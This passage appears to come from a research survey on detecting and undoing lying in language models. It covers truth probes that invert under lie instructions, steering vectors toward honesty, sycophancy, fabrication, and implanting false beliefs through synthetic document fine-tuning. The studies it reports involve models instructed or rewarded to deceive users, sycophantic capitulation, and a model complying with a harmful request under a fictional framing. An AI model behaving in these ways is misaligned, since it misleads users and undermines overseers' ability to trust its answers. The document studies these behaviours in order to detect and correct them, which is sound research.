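The labels also explain why transfer in the other direction produced an inversion. A probe trained on the dishonest-person dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Its training data labeled false statements as honest, so if it learned literal truth, it learned it with true and false reversed. The inversion therefore doesn't require any change in how the model represents ordinary facts.

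A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even when transfer between two datasets fails. But the training labels marked true statements as honest in ordinary contexts and false statements as honest under the dishonest-person prompt. A direction that tracked only literal truth couldn't fit both sets of labels, so the joint direction probably captures something closer to honesty toward the user. A mixed-context probe doesn't have this problem because its labels track truth in every context.

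To look for general and specific directions together, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. They repeated this until they had several perpendicular directions that worked across datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a scenario about concealing insider trading. After they removed these directions and those shared by only some datasets, probes trained on one dataset still worked on that dataset but were near chance on the others.

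In another experiment, they erased everything that a linear probe could use to classify one kind of statement. Probes retrained on the other kinds still classified their own data perfectly, but each now transferred to only some kinds. This is good evidence that different kinds of truth share some directions but not all. It is weaker evidence that the model uses a general direction, because training a probe on many datasets could combine narrower directions into a general one.

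Chat training may have widened the gap for sycophancy. Probes trained on factual, definitional, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model of Llama-3.3-70B's family and 0.62 in the chat model. In the Qwen models, the gap appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so part of it may depend on the probe's settings.

### Whose opinion the probe finds

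Training a probe without labels means researchers don't have to choose between labelling by truth and labelling by the required answer, but the probe may still learn to track something other than truth. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, their label-free method, contrast-consistent search, stayed accurate in UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question, while the model's own answers got worse. In the decoder, which produces the answer, the method's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the model's own accuracy did.

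The prefix's unusual format could have caused the drop, rather than the model being misled. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect. Their test is therefore better evidence that the method works on unusual prompts than that it works when the model is misled.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that contrast-consistent search has no built-in preference for truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question and let $h$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 otherwise. Set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two terms that the method minimises are then

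$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0 .$$

The property could be whether the prompt ends with the word "Banana". The proof shows only that such a probe would be optimal, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training produces one. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the ends of prompts about film reviews and read layer 30 of the 80-layer model Chinchilla-70B. The label-free probes dropped to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many runs of contrast-consistent search instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

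They then replaced the random word with a character's opinion. Each prompt gave Alice's opinion of the review as positive or negative, again at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the real sentiment. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment, so the model hadn't lost that information. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes trained without labels might be detecting whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

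In a subtler test, worked examples showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She dislikes capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. The prompt never gave her view of the new text. On company texts, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give and the rest predicted the right one, though the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues used the other topics to decide which end of each probe meant "correct", so they could detect a reversal. Two other label-free methods still mostly gave the right answers.

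Alice's stated opinion probably had a different effect from the misleading prefixes because it varied from one review to the next, which gave contrast-consistent search another feature to find. Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in front of every question, which shifts all the activations in a similar way, and the method subtracts the average. In a related result from Mallen and colleagues, the method recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when they trained it only on Alice's easy ones, but 15% when they trained it on both characters' prompts together.

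A supervised probe can also follow the model's own opinion. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked them to judge their answers. Lu trained difference-in-means probes on correctness in one subject and tested them in the other, using only right answers that the model had rejected and wrong answers that it had endorsed. In all eight comparisons, the probes ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones.

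Lu read the activations before asking for the verdict, so the probes weren't just detecting "Yes" or "No". Lu also selected cases in which the model was confident. These probes would make poor fact-checkers because they follow what the model treats as true, but that is closer to what researchers want for detecting lies. A low score on objectively true statements therefore needn't be an inversion, because the model may treat them as false.

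### Controls for a study of lying

A sound study needs several controls on the training data and the scoring:

- Train one probe on honest prompts and another on a mixture of honest and lying prompts, with truth as the label and the same number of examples for each. Neither Jayabahu nor von Klinski and colleagues changed only the mixture.
- Vary the symbols for the answers, then report the rate of false answers separately for each true answer. Jayabahu's two models that told every rival the same bit passed a check for always using the same letter, because the letter for that bit kept changing. Only the separate rates (0% and 100% truthful in Llama's case) exposed them.
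- Report frozen and refitted probes together, for every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the honest-only probe's AUROC was 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 and 0.056 at the end, so even the depth of an inversion depends on where one looks.
- Keep some prompt wordings entirely out of training. Jayabahu trained probes to detect an instruction to deceive and tested whether they could also tell obedient replies from disobedient ones. With one wording held out, the AUROC was 0.607. With another, it was 0.080.
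- Collect enough cases where the model disobeys. If it obeys a lie instruction 99% of the time and the analysis needs 25 failures, that takes about $25/0.01 = 2{,}500$ trials. A model that always obeys can't show whether a probe follows the instruction or the lie.
- For a label-free probe, decide which end means "true" on separate data, and add an irrelevant feature such as "Banana" to see whether the probe switches to it.

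## Steering toward truth or honesty to undo a misleading prompt

Mixed-context probes show that a model's activations can still separate true from false while it lies. Steering adds a vector to those activations as the model runs, in order to change its answer. The vectors that work best mostly come from comparing prompts that ask for lies with prompts that ask for honesty, while truth directions have had less success. When a vector from such a comparison makes a lying model tell the truth, it may simply cancel the instruction to lie rather than revive a suppressed belief.

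### The operation and its choices

Steering replaces the activation $h$ at some layer and token position with

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. If $h = (2, 1)$, $d = (0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 3$, the later layers receive $(2, 4)$ instead of $(2, 1)$. A related operation, ablation, removes whatever the activation already has along the direction: $h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$.

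The steering direction is usually a difference in means or the weights of a probe. The choice of layer matters because later layers have to act on the change. Some researchers steer several layers at once, and steering can cover every token or only the last one before the answer.

Steering strength is hard to compare across layers because activations grow through the model. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu steered, their median length rose from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40. An $\alpha$ of 100 would overwhelm the activations at layer 8 but barely change those at layer 40. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, therefore set $\alpha$ to a chosen fraction of the average activation length. Steering too strongly damages the text, so a fall in lying means little unless the replies still make sense.

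### "This is true" and "I am being honest"

A steering vector can represent whether a statement is true or whether the speaker is being honest. Researchers get a truth vector by comparing activations on true and false statements under one prompt, and an honesty vector by comparing activations on the same statements under honest and lying prompts.

The two-component model shows why the difference matters. With a truth signal of 1 and an answer signal of 3, a true statement under a lie instruction is at $(1, -3)$ and a false one is at $(-1, 3)$. If the language model answers "True" whenever the second number is positive, it gets both wrong.

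| Vector added | Answer to the true statement | Answer to the false statement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False | True | 0% |
| Truth signal only, $(4, 0)$ | False | True | 0% |
| Honest-only direction, $1.5 \times (1, 3)$ | True | True | 50% |
| Honesty, added before the answer forms | True | False | 100% |

The truth signal alone changes neither answer, because the model's output depends on the second number. The honest-only direction moves the two statements to $(2.5, 1.5)$ and $(0.5, 7.5)$, and the model now calls both true. Accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, but the answers no longer depend on the statement.

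A fixed vector can't correct both answers, because the second number has to rise for the true statement and fall for the false one. An honesty vector can avoid this problem by acting in earlier layers, where the instruction to lie is still a separate signal with the same value for every statement. Reversing that signal lets the later layers compute the right answer in each case.

Researchers who report only overall accuracy, or test only true statements, could mistake the pattern in the third row for honesty. This error is less likely with open questions, because a push toward "True" doesn't obviously favour "Canberra" over "Sydney" when the model is asked for Australia's capital.

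Steering toward truth or honesty became prominent in 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads toward a "truthful" direction. On questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised Alpaca's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues steered models along directions for broader traits, including honesty and emotions. Neither result shows what steering does under a lie instruction, which tells the model to avoid an answer it could otherwise produce.

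Later work has also shown that a single vector often represents several concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues' "happiness" vector could make a model comply with harmful requests. Hiramatsu's group developed a method that breaks a difference-in-means vector into components. They found components related to refusal in a vector for unsafe replies, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. An honesty vector could similarly include components for caution, formality or a tendency to refuse.

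### Steering models that were told to lie

Huan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layers 10 to 15, where their earlier experiments had found that the model prepares the lie. They used the direction derived from their 200 pairs of lying and honest prompts. When instructed to lie, the model answered honestly 20% of the time. Steering toward honesty raised this to 60%, and steering toward lying lowered it to 0%.

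The steered activations moved toward those of truthful answers, and the later, unsteered layers moved them further in the same direction, as one would expect if the vector weakened the instruction and the rest of the model then worked more or less normally. Accuracy on MMLU, an exam benchmark of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 61.3% to 59.7%, at the strength that gave 60% honest answers. Steering toward lying at half that strength lowered it more, to 57.1%.

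An honesty vector doesn't always produce an honest reply. In one example, the system prompt instructed the model to lie maliciously about a cake that was slightly burnt and tasted bad. Steering away from malice made the model call the cake "divine". Adding honesty as well made the model tell a milder lie with one true detail, saying the cake had "turned out beautifully" though it was "a bit golden brown".

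Luikham obtained larger effects in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt stated a fact, such as that a delivery vehicle had needed remote help to finish its trip, and told the model to deceive the user by making something up (fabrication) or leaving out relevant information (omission). Luikham subtracted deception vectors at every token in layers 19 to 32. Another language model scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100, so the figures below are average scores, not rates of lying.

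| Source of the vector | Fabrication score | Omission score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 91.0 | 79.9 |
| Instructed deception, last prompt token | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Instructed deception, response | 19.1 | 58.0 |
| Uninstructed deception, last prompt token | 37.8 | 40.2 |
| Uninstructed deception, response | 60.0 | 95.2 |
| Random vectors | 82.7–92.3 | 79.3–81.0 |

The best vectors didn't make the replies less coherent, but the vector in the second-to-last row cut the coherence score from 91 to 48 in the omission tests, which makes its deception score of 95.2 hard to interpret. Each score covers only the kind of deception that the vector targeted, so a steered model that stops inventing facts could still leave out an important one.

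The vectors also worked when the prompt offered an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The average omission score fell from 49.7 to 17.4 with the best instructed vector and to 14.0 with the matching uninstructed one. Fabrication was rare in this setting, so Luikham examined only the scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated. The instructed vector made the replies honest in 97% of these scenarios, but random vectors did so in 35% on average. Both figures are probably too high because the original replies were selected for high scores, and some would have scored lower on a second attempt even without steering.

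The last prompt token was the best place to find a steering vector, even though probes there could barely detect uninstructed deception. Luikham has no firm explanation. Perhaps the vector changes how the model approaches its reply, while the decision to deceive in a particular case comes later.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests steering on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure to lie. Without steering, Llama-3.3-70B was honest in 53.6% of cases. Three methods of honesty steering raised this to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest for facts the model knew or the prompt supplied, and smaller for statistics. Because MASK compares replies with the model's own beliefs, these gains can't come simply from the model learning the right answers.

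### Roles that reward lying and users who are wrong

Huan and colleagues also applied their honesty vector to a sales agent, which had three rounds of conversation to sell a buyer a product with known flaws. When they varied the agent's personality through the prompt, more honest agents generally sold less. Steering toward honesty also reduced sales, but the steered agents generally sold more than prompted agents with the same honesty score. Steering away from honesty improved on prompting only at the dishonest extreme.

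This is good evidence that the vector is useful outside explicit lie instructions. However, a salesman has a reason to hide a product's flaws, while a model playing Darwin makes false claims that the character honestly believes. None of these steering experiments tests whether an honesty vector would leave Darwin's belief in the aether alone or pull the model out of the role.

An assigned role may change what a steering vector does. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steered a model along the same direction under two personas. Under an evil persona, the average evilness rating of its replies rose from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the ordinary assistant persona, the rating stayed at 1.02 at every steering strength. The vector seems to have amplified whichever persona was active, and reversing it pulled the evil persona back toward the assistant's voice. Undoing a role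 may therefore require a vector for the role rather than one for truth.

Steering can reduce a model's agreement with a mistaken user by making the model better at noticing the error, or by making it disagree more whether or not the user is right. Tests that contain only wrong opinions can't distinguish these. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also tested correct opinions and found that its difference-in-means vector reduced agreement with those too. The model's activations distinguished sycophantic agreement from agreement with correct statements, but the vector overlapped equally with both. The problem is the same as with a truth vector that makes every answer "True", except that this vector favours disagreement.

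In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations. Configurations that began with more sycophancy improved more (a correlation of 0.75), but the rates after steering were fairly similar across configurations. If every configuration ends near the same rate, the worst ones necessarily improve most, so the correlation does little to explain why the steering vector works.

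The success of other attempts has depended heavily on where the vector was applied. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied models that abandon a right answer after the user disagrees. Probes could detect this behaviour in the residual stream, but steering worked only in a small set of middle-layer attention heads. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no workable vector. It treats being able to decode a direction as a precondition for steering with it.

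Vectors that don't target sycophancy can still reduce it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reused vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" and "Judge", which Lu and colleagues had released with the Assistant Axis. Vectors of this kind achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction from a targeted vector, and the model stayed accurate when the user was right. They also pointed in largely different directions from the sycophancy vector, so a successful reduction doesn't identify a unique internal cause of the model's agreement with the user.

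Steering can also change the kind of errors that remain. In *Beacon* (2025), it removed most of the openly emotional agreement, but the remaining failures were increasingly hedged agreement with the user. The evidence is thin, with only 15 errors before steering and 11 after. Still, a scorer that checks only for explicit agreement could miss the hedged kind.

### Good readouts that are weak levers

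In Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals, the mixed-context probe read the secret bit perfectly and the honest-only probe inverted. Steering reversed their usefulness.

On the Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards to lie, steering with the mixed-context direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. Steering had more effect on the instructed version of Gemma. At layer 32, when the secret bit was 1, this version told rivals the truth 41.9% of the time without steering. Across the strengths tested, this rate ranged from 36.5% to 52.4% with the mixed-context direction and from 16.1% to 92.9% with the honest-only direction.

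The large second range does not reflect honesty. When the secret bit was 0, the truthful rate stayed at zero throughout with the mixed-context direction and almost throughout with the honest-only one. A vector that points toward "the bit is 1" can make the model more truthful only when the bit is 1. At layer 24, strong steering along either direction made the model give every rival the same bit, so it told the truth only when the secret bit matched that answer.

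Jayabahu repeated the comparison at five layers.

| Layer (of 42) | Cosine between the two directions | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | Similar for both directions |
| 16 | 0.986 | Similar for both directions |
| 24 | 0.773 | Honest-only direction stronger, until both take full control |
| 32 | 0.603 | Honest-only direction much stronger |
| 40 | 0.540 | Almost none for either direction |

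The two-component model could explain the results at layers 24 and 32. On this account, the honest-only direction includes some of the answer signal, so adding it changes the answer directly. The mixed-context direction has lost that signal and therefore has little effect. By layer 40, the language model may already have turned its chosen bit into a letter, which would explain why neither direction has much effect there. Jayabahu's data don't establish this account, and the mixed-context direction can sometimes steer the answer too. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the truthful rate from 0 to 0.569 when the bit was 1, but only at about twice the strength at which the honest-only direction had reached 1.000.

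Jayabahu tried to remove the mixed-context direction from the activations, but a new probe could still recover the truth bit perfectly from what was left. The model's unchanged behaviour therefore also can't show that the model doesn't use the truth.

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. The experiment used Gemma-2-9B under a deceptive prompt and the general truth direction defined by Bürger and colleagues. At layer 20, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Ablating it changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction had some causal effect.

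A sparse autoencoder then split each activation into features. If feature $i$ has activity $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, a probe with weights $w$ gives a score of roughly

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

The alignment $w \cdot d_i$ doesn't measure how active the feature is. A feature with alignment 0.9 and activity 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with alignment 0.3 and activity 2 adds 0.6. The researchers removed several sets of 16 features, including one chosen for both alignment and activity and another whose features ranked highly for both alignment and effect on the output.

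| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Ranked highly by both probe and output | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The most aligned features moved the probe's score about three times as far as the features in the second row, but changed half as many answers. So a feature can have a large effect on a probe's score but little effect on the model's answers. The first row shows that the probe can still help identify what the model uses, if feature activity is also taken into account.

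None of this made the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked highly by both measures changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The paper presents the imbalance as evidence of control in a consistent direction, but the model had originally answered "True" to 710 statements, so there were far more "True" answers to change. Removing the features changed 12% of the original "True" answers and 4% of the original "False" answers.

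The fall in accuracy is more informative because, together with the number of flips, it implies that at least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" were on true statements that the model had been calling true despite the instruction. The removed features seem to have contributed to these answers that went against the instruction. The baseline is also a poor example of lying, because the model answered "True" to almost everything instead of reversing each answer.

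Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap when a model invents facts instead of lying. Gemma 2 2B often names a capital for the made-up country Norlandia when asked for one, but a probe on its activations distinguished real things from invented ones perfectly from layer 5 onward. The difference-in-means direction between the two groups detected invented things just as well, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more.

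Galeone and colleagues also built directions from the output matrix, which has a row for each word. For detection, they subtracted the average row of confident opening words from that of cautious ones. For control, they did the same with words that open compliant replies and refusals. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They regard this small but consistent value as a signature of the gap between detection and control.

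The word lists overlap, however. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" has opposite signs. If all the rows were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of

$$\frac{1/20}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.11 .$$

The consistent value could therefore mostly reflect the choice of words. The detection direction taken from activations avoids this problem. Its cosine with the control direction was $-0.06$, so the broader finding that detection and control directions are far from aligned still holds.

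As a partial fix, they turned the detection direction 15 degrees toward the control direction and added it. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. But they didn't test the unturned direction on the same questions. In a smaller trial with 20 invented things, the model refused 85% with the unturned direction and 90% with the turned one, a difference of one question. The angle between the two directions also didn't predict behaviour, since Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle and refused every invented item without steering.

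### The same vector later in a conversation

Even an effective steering vector may stop working, or have the opposite effect, when the context changes. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with the conversations about consciousness and chakras that had reversed their truth probe. Steering required a direction at the token before the answer, so they trained a new probe there to predict whether the right answer was "Yes" or "No". They again included opposite-day prompts in the training data.

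Steering along this direction pushed Gemma 3 27B toward "Yes" on every kind of question when the prompt contained no conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering pushed it toward "No" on questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, the effect of steering stayed roughly the same. Training on opposite-day prompts therefore didn't guarantee a stable effect, and a successful test in one long conversation didn't predict the result in another.

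"Yes" was the right answer to half of the questions, so neither push should make the model more truthful overall. The reversal also doesn't test the direction used in the main experiments, which was read after the answer.

### What a truthful answer after steering implies about belief

A fixed steering vector contains no information about any particular question, so if it makes a model answer many different questions correctly, the model must still have had access to the answers. Huan and colleagues' steering results therefore agree with their earlier results from removing attention heads, which also showed that facts stay available under a lie instruction. Luikham's results are weaker evidence of this, because the prompt stated the fact and the steered model could have copied it.

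Restoring the right answer through steering shows that the model can access the fact, but not that it kept believing it while lying. Deleting the lie instruction from the prompt would also restore the right answer, and that wouldn't show what the model represented during the lie. An honesty vector at layers 10 to 15 may work in much the same way, by weakening the instruction before the lie is complete. The later layers could then retrieve or keep a fact that they would otherwise have lost or overwritten.

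Steering in a later layer leaves less room for this, but a fixed push there also favours one answer. A late intervention would be stronger evidence if it corrected both wrong "True" and wrong "False" answers without using the correct labels to choose the push for each statement. Jayabahu's late vectors changed many answers but didn't do that.

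## Testing whether a belief changed or only the answer

To find out whether a model still believes the truth while it lies, researchers need to define what would count as a belief in a language model. They also need tests that can distinguish a change in belief from a change in the answer alone. Researchers disagree about the definition, and each test can fail in known ways.

### What would count as a belief

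Economists often infer people's beliefs from bets. Some payment rules even make honesty the best policy. Under the Brier score, someone who announces a probability $x$ for a claim receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. If their real probability is $p$, they expect to receive

$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2],$$

which is largest when $x = p$. Someone who is 90% sure expects 91 cents for announcing 0.9, 90 cents for announcing 1 and 75 cents for announcing 0.5.

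Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this doesn't work for language models, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. They would rather look inside the model for a representation that works like a belief. It should meet four standards, each to a reasonable degree:

- **Accuracy:** what a probe decodes is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
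- **Coherence:** rewording a sentence doesn't change the result, and a sentence and its negation get opposite results.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe reads truth. Early probes failed on negated sentences, and when Herrmann and Levinstein rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, training on some negated sentences didn't make the probes reliable on other negated sentences. More varied data help, but some confounds are almost impossible to remove. Researchers can only label claims whose truth is well established, and for those claims "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online".

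If a model stores truth along one line but swaps the true and false ends from one subject to another, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two ways of decoding, which fails the uniformity standard. By the same reasoning, a direction that swaps its ends under a lie instruction isn't a uniform representation of belief, though the direction that a mixed-context probe finds might be. The use standard is harder to check because a liar also benefits from true beliefs, so more accurate beliefs won't necessarily make a model more honest.

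Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a belief should change during a conversation. A rough guide is that only evidence should change a belief, which is the principle behind Schouten and colleagues' tests with premises. A prompt that reports a new astronomical discovery offers evidence, so a model that treats the prompt as reliable might reasonably change its beliefs. The instruction "Answer every question wrongly" offers no evidence about astronomy, so a model that changed its beliefs about astronomy in response would be malfunctioning.

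Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, doubt that a chat model literally has beliefs. On their view, it continues the text as some character would, and there is no more authentic speaker underneath: "it is role-play all the way down". If a model's training data end before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and it says that France are the champions, they would describe it as playing a well-informed person from 2018, who would believe that.

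Researchers can distinguish three kinds of false statement by a model's behaviour. If the model is making something up, its answer will vary widely when the user regenerates it. If it is playing an honest character with wrong information, the answer will stay much the same. A deceptive character may also repeat itself, but it has to adapt its lies to what each listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer will lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so a user who plays both buyers can catch the lie by comparing the answers.

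The model may sometimes have no settled answer to hide. When a chatbot "thinks of an object" for twenty questions and reveals it at the end, regenerating the last reply sometimes produces a different object that also fits the earlier answers. This is less likely for basic facts, which the training data settle. Shanahan and colleagues focus on models before fine-tuning and acknowledge that fine-tuning could make the distinction between the model and its character less clear.

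On the role-play view, we can still ask whether a model has a truth signal that stays the same across the characters it plays. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on what a model represents internally, and such a signal would help a model play both honest and dishonest characters.

A more practical approach is to define belief by what it does. *Believe It or Not* counts a fact as more deeply believed if the model uses it in related reasoning, maintains it when challenged and represents it in the same way as facts learned in ordinary training. Sutradhar and Roger define belief more bluntly, saying that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. These definitions allow for partial beliefs, but a model that kept up a pretence well enough would also count as believing the fact.

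### When a probe and an answer disagree

Early research on hidden beliefs often compared a probe's output with the model's answer. If the probe indicated that a claim was false and the model called it true, the model seemed to be lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that such disagreements can arise in three ways. The numbers below are made up.

| Type | Probe's probability for the right answer | Model's probability for the right answer |
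|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Deception | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Heterogeneity | High on some questions, low on others | High on a different set of questions |

In the first row, the probe is right and the model commits to a wrong answer, but the model's activations on that question are ambiguous, so it isn't hiding a confident belief. Many disagreements were of this kind, and the probes often did better only because they handled uncertain questions better. Confident contradictions, the only type that resembles lying, were rare except on CREAK, a dataset of common-sense claims about people and things. Sometimes the probe and the model were good at different questions, so combining them improved accuracy. In a 2023 talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper urged researchers to be very cautious about describing models as deceptive or as having hidden knowledge.

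Nobody had told these models to lie, so the rarity of confident contradictions is little evidence about the effect of lie instructions. Confidence still matters when models are told to lie, but AUROC ignores it. A mixed-context probe that gives every true statement a probability of 0.52 and every false one 0.48 has a perfect AUROC. Studies of lying should therefore report the probe's probabilities too, although these are only a rough guide to the model's own confidence.

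### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

*Believe It or Not* tests whether a model can be made to believe false facts. The researchers implanted 24 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some contradicted basic knowledge (e.g. gravity follows an inverse cube law), some were subtle technical errors, and others concerned recent events from before or after the model's training data ended.

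The study compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 written for each fact. The second edited the model's weights to replace one association with another. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

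One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used this fact by asking for smart-oven code, safety rules for bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asking it to find the error in a text, or having another model argue with it for four turns.

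| Test | System prompt | Direct editing | Document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Keeps to it under challenge | Often gives it up | Poorly | Mostly, except for the most implausible facts |
| Ordinary truth probe reads it as true | Mostly | Less often | Mostly, except for the most implausible facts |
| Stricter probe can still detect it as false | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly, except for the most plausible facts |

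When the model was prompted, an ordinary truth probe inverted, which looks like a changed belief, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. The same kind of challenge made Sturgeon and colleagues' fine-tuned characters abandon most of the errors of their period. An inverted probe and reasoning from a falsehood are therefore not enough to show a lasting change in belief.

The stricter probe resembles a mixed-context probe. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics with no implanted facts, and trained a probe to separate true from false on all but one topic. This required a direction that still tracked the truth after the implanting. When the facts were implanted by document fine-tuning, the probe failed to identify any of the false facts about events after the training data, or three of the five about earlier events. It identified most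 of the other false facts.

Detecting a false fact with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The researchers also left ambiguous replies out of the behavioural scores, so a model that hedged on most questions could still score highly.

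Some models also passed one test and failed another. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. In Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning didn't consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

Sutradhar and Roger added a useful check on whether the model names the prompt as its source. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact from its prompt in 30% of replies, but it usually cited the prompt, and only 8% of replies used the fact without doing so. After the model was trained on documents about 10,000 other facts, it used a new fact as its own knowledge in 86% of replies to simple questions, up from 9%. These beliefs were weaker under repeated challenge than those from training on a single fact.

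They then rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores further. They acknowledge that this may only have taught the model not to mention the prompt. Training on a test makes it less informative about belief.

A belief should also affect behaviour beyond its own subject. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written by someone with a particular belief about themselves. On parts of a questionnaire that the training hadn't covered, the models chose replies that fit the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. On factual questions they could answer, models with the belief "I am incapable" also said "I don't know" three to six times as often as those with the opposite belief.

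The effect persisted when the researchers gave the model another role. A persona prompt describing the same belief had a shallower effect, and similarity in wording could explain almost all of it. This agrees with the results on implanted facts. The "I don't know" answers also show that a model can change one belief, about itself, and answer differently about facts it may still represent correctly.

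### Believing and pretending to believe

The usual belief tests can give a perfect score to a model that is only pretending. In a 2025 experiment posted on an online forum, Llama 3.3 70B received a system prompt instructing it to pretend that honey spoils quickly and to answer every question accordingly. The model scored 100% on four earlier measures of belief, which used multiple-choice and open questions. It still scored close to 100% when the prompt also stated the true fact or warned that the model had learned something false.

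The persuasive prompts in *Believe It or Not* did much worse under a similar warning. The facts and questions differed, but the wording may also matter, because an instruction to pretend gives a model a reason to keep up the pretense when challenged, which a false statement alone does not. Robustness under challenge could then partly measure how clearly the model was told to pretend.

One can defend these tests by saying they are meant for straightforward questions, which is reasonable for a model in ordinary use. This defence doesn't work for lie instructions and assigned roles, because the pretence is part of the prompt.

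To separate belief from pretending, the experiment made pretending conflict with another goal. A model trained to avoid harm should refuse to act out a dangerous falsehood but might still act on one it believed. The new false fact was that bleach works as a sports drink, and users asked whether they should drink it. The pretend prompt scored highest, at only about 20%, and document fine-tuning scored lower.

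A commenter replied that the fine-tuned model hadn't learned the bleach claim well, perhaps because some of the generated documents contradicted it. They suggested using a fact that is harmless by itself but dangerous when combined with a question. An example is training a model to believe that uranium is lighter than air, then asking whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. The remedy also assumes that models don't cause harm while role-playing. The same forum post describes a case where the reasoning model R1 complied with a harmful request even though it had noted that the setting was fictional.

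### Measuring beliefs and choices separately

Another approach is to separately measure what a model represents and what it does, then compare the two. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model. The model had to cross a 9-by-9 grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step and didn't tell the model to lie or fail.

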